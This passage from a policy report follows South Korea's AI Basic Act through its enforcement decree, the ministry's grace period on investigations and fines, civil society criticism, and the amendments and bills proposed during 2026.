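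The Commission's seventh recommendation, the one most directly relevant to the grace period, asked the ministry to delete the clause allowing it to decline investigations, because the Act had not authorised the ministry to create such exceptions by decree. With fines on hold, investigations and orders would be the main means of enforcement left, so any exception to them would matter more. BSA asked for further restrictions, under which officials would need reasonable grounds to start an investigation and a court's permission to enter a company's premises.

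On 29 December, 15 organisations called on the government to accept all the recommendations. The signatories included PSPD, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and MINBYUN's digital information committee, as well as trade unions, consumer groups and human rights educators. Their statement does not mention the fines. The organisations accused the ministry of using the decree to relax the responsibilities of companies and public authorities beyond what the Act allowed, and of adopting very few of the views that civil society had submitted since the Act's drafting.

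The signatories also doubted that the ministry would consider the comments it had just received. On 24 December, two days after the comment period ended, the ministry had held a session to explain the decree. They inferred that the session was mainly for industry, though they acknowledged that its content was not public.

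## What took effect in January 2026 and what followed

The duties in Articles 31 to 35 took effect with the rest of the Act on 22 January 2026, so the suspension bill did not delay them. There is no known report of whether the Assembly rejected the bill, merged it into another or left it in committee. If it is still pending, it will lapse when the Assembly's four-year term ends in May 2028, as the earlier AI bill did in 2024. It would probably need rewriting, because its sponsors meant it to postpone duties that had not yet begun.

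### The December amendment

The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, shortly before the Act took effect, and the government promulgated the amendment on 20 January 2026. Some changes, such as the reorganisation of the presidential AI committee, applied from 22 January, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Others needed a further decree and started on 21 July. The law firm lists no change to Articles 31 to 35 or to their starting date, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's list of the amended Act's articles (2026) still contains all five.

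Most of the amendment promotes the use of AI. It provides for AI research institutes and for investment in start-ups through a state venture fund. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy goods and services. A product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI, or if the ministry adds it by notice. The association's check is separate from the question of whether a system is high-impact. Priority in public purchasing was the incentive to carry out the voluntary assessment in Article 35, and a preference for AI products in general may weaken that incentive.

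The amendment also created a category of "AI-vulnerable" people, meaning those who have difficulty using AI products and services. The government must give them a say in policy and may pay some or all of their costs. The ministry's draft decree of May 2026 included disabled people, people over 65, women returning to work, farmers and job seekers. The ministry listed job seekers because they may be unable to afford good AI services, not because employers use AI to screen them. Under these rules, an applicant could get help paying for an AI service but still could not demand an explanation from an employer that relied on an AI ranking.

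### The grace period as adopted

The grace period comes from a Science Ministry announcement, not from the Act. Shin & Kim reported in February that it lasts at least a year from 22 January 2026 and covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. The ministry said it would investigate only in extremely exceptional cases, such as a fatal accident or a human rights violation that causes a serious social problem.

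This gave companies considerably more leeway than the 2025 plan, under which officials would still have investigated and issued orders. The ministry would now normally not investigate a company that sold software for ranking job applicants without any human supervision. A complaint from one rejected applicant would hardly count as an exceptional case. Evidence that the software had turned away thousands of women or disabled people might, but the ministry would decide. It is also unclear whether the ministry would fine a company after investigating an exceptional case.

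The adopted version removed most of the risk of investigation that BSA had complained about in December. A company that ignores its duties is still breaking the law, but in practice the arrangement resembles a suspension while it lasts. It is shorter than the three years in Hwang's bill, and the ministry can end it without the Assembly. Operators of high-impact AI must still publish the main points of their safeguards, although nobody is likely to penalise them if they don't.

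Seungmin Helen Lee gives the example of Grok, a model from the American company xAI, which in the month the Act took effect could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit images. Lee notes that the Act would have required only a label on the images, with a fine of up to 30 million won for omitting it. The ministry has less power than this suggests, because it can impose the fine only after a company disobeys an order, and during the grace period officials would first have had to treat the case as exceptional. Criminal law protected the victims. Since October 2024 it has punished making such images with up to seven years in prison, whether or not the maker intended to distribute them.

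### The final decree and the Human Rights Commission's requests

The government issued the final enforcement decree on 21 January, a month after the Human Rights Commission gave its opinion on the draft. Shin & Kim's summary of the decree shows that the ministry refused at least two of the Commission's requests. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) ("Regulating even in-house AI?") reported an October 2026 complaint by large companies that indicates the ministry refused a third.

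| The Commission's request | Position after the final decree | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold of 10^25 operations for the largest systems | 10^26, with two further conditions | Refused |
| Operators to keep safety documents for ten years | Five years | Refused |
| A firm duty to cooperate, instead of a duty to try | Developers need only try to give information to companies that use their systems | Apparently refused |
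| Emotion recognition at work and in schools to count as high-impact | No such addition in Shin & Kim's summary | Probably refused |
| Protection for affected persons, such as job applicants | Duties fall only on AI business operators | No new protection known |

None of the Commission's eight recommendations is known to have been accepted, though comparing the draft with the final text might reveal smaller changes. It is also unclear whether the clause on declining investigations was deleted, as the Commission requested. That clause will matter more once the ministry resumes routine investigations.

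In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, Chang Yeo-kyung complained more broadly that nobody had consulted the Commission about the assessment of AI's effects on basic rights, and that its views were "not reflected in the process at all". The Science Ministry and its agencies review these assessments internally. The criticism fits what is known of the decree but is too strong for the Act itself. In the second part of the interview, Chang says the law covers affected persons and impact assessments because of the human rights approach that campaigners and the Commission had promoted together.

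The decree also left the rules incomplete. The ministry published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact operators in March 2026 and another on the safety of the largest systems in July. According to Busan Ilbo, it had finalised neither by 29 October. More than nine months after the duties began, companies still lacked final instructions on how to comply with Articles 32 and 34. This supports industry's complaint that the law started before the rules were ready. It is also a fair reason for the ministry not to punish mistakes under those two articles, but it does not justify the same leniency when a company fails to tell users that a product runs on AI.

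### The groups' response

The civil society groups began 2026 by responding to the government's draft national AI action plan, which was broader than the Act and set out how the government meant to introduce AI across the public sector and the economy. The presidential AI committee took comments on the draft from 16 December to 4 January. The groups submitted a 41-page opinion on the last day and presented it at PSPD's offices on 8 January, two weeks before the Act took effect. Their press notice, *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개* (2026), lists 17 hosts, including PSPD, MINBYUN's digital information committee, the Institute for Digital Rights and the Digital Justice Network.

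The groups argued that the plan concentrated on developing and using AI and did little to control its risks or hold companies responsible. They objected that it assumed the law would change to let AI companies use personal data in its original form. They also wanted the plan to include rights and redress for people affected by AI. They had made largely the same demands about the Act. They invited speakers on labour, health and welfare, defence, women and culture to describe what was at stake in each field. The committee finalised the plan in February, with 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations, according to Seungmin Helen Lee.

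The groups have since suffered a setback on personal data. Kwon (2026) explains in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* that on 20 August 2026 the Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act to let companies develop AI with personal data they have lawfully collected. A company must show a public need, show that pseudonymised or anonymous data would not be enough, take extra safety measures, and obtain the approval of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The change takes effect six months after promulgation, so no earlier than late February 2027. Chang had said that a similar proposal arguably dismantled core principles of data protection, because the commission's approval would replace the person's consent. The conditions address part of this objection, but not the part about consent. The amendment also weakens the privacy law that supporters of delaying the AI Basic Act could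 cite.

In late March 2026, civil society organisations formed the Civil Society Joint Action for Strengthening AI Accountability and Publicness (AI Civil Action), a coalition of digital rights, women's and environmental groups. Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation that the AI Basic Act was the coalition's main concern.

The coalition also criticised how the government makes AI policy. Chang cited a special law on data centres, which the Assembly's science committee approved without consulting the committees responsible for the environment. The coalition learned of the bill only after it had cleared committee, and the full chamber passed it within days. Chang also complained that the presidential AI committee had very few representatives of citizens and workers, and that about 80% of its members were men. Chang believed the Science Ministry ran the committee almost entirely, so policies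 on care or employment became plans for supporting industry. One example was a proposal to put care robots in elderly people's homes. Chang said the government had not asked whether the robots would improve their care.

AI Civil Action is not known to have published a list of the amendments it wants to the Act. Chang's interviews suggest some likely ones, especially a procedure for affected persons to obtain an explanation and challenge a decision. The coalition held several workshops during 2026, then announced a public forum in Seoul for 6 November, with one discussion on AI in the public interest and another on accountability. It hoped to agree on common tasks there, according to Digital Justice Network's *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026) ("Stop the runaway AI"). The network's website refers readers to Jinbonet's site for its history and staff, which supports the view that the two are the same organisation.

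### New bills and the question of enforcement

Lawmakers kept proposing changes to the Act, but the known bills of 2026 would alter the duties rather than delay them. Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (An, 2026) describes eight of them, and none of those eight would suspend Articles 31 to 35.

Some bills would add controls. Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party wanted the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) may do. The bill closest to the civil society groups' demands came from Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party. It would treat AI as high-impact if the AI significantly affects decisions about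 workers' postings, tasks or management. The bill would cover the robotic patrol dogs at Hyundai Steel's plant only if managers used what the robots recorded to make such decisions.

Two bills would change the labelling rules. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party proposed exempting simple editing, such as correcting colours. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed that developers add machine-readable marks and that companies offering services add visible labels. Ahn's proposal addresses the problem that a service company may not be able to add an invisible watermark to the output of another company's model.

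Cho (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act by late September, including 212 on transparency and 117 on whether a system was high-impact. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told Cho that "significant effect" should be defined in a statute or binding decree rather than a ministry notice.

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests in October. Those that Busan Ilbo describes would narrow or clarify the duties, and none would postpone them. The federation wanted lighter treatment for AI that companies use only internally, unless it is high-impact. The decree already exempts internal use from some or all of the notice and labelling duties, but the federation said it was unclear how the Act applied to systems shared within a business group.

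Another of its requests, which would affect the public more, is that operators of high-impact AI no longer have to publish the main points of their safeguards. Developers would instead have to give the information to the companies using their systems. A company that adapts a model for a hospital might then know more about that model. The firm duty on developers also resembles what the Human Rights Commission had asked for. But patients, job applicants and journalists would lose the only part of the safeguards they can look up themselves.

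The Act changed again in the autumn, though not in these respects. On 13 October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported the passage of an amendment requiring publicly funded projects to share their AI training data through a central service. On 6 November, the day set for AI Civil Action's forum, the presidential committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, up from 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. According to Park Jong-jin's *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다* (2026), the committee wanted ministries to consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. The committee also made closing the legal gap on defence and security AI one of its four aims, though the groups had wanted the Act itself to cover such systems.

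As of 5 December 2026, there were no known reports of an investigation, corrective order or fine under the Act. The ministry had also not announced an end date or an extension for the grace period, which Busan Ilbo still described on 29 October as lasting at least a year. The earliest it could end is therefore 22 January 2027. Lee recommends that the government phase in enforcement, with higher fines, instead of extending the grace period. The EU's example only partly supports a longer delay. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) points out in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, but its duties to disclose and label AI have applied since 2 August 2026.
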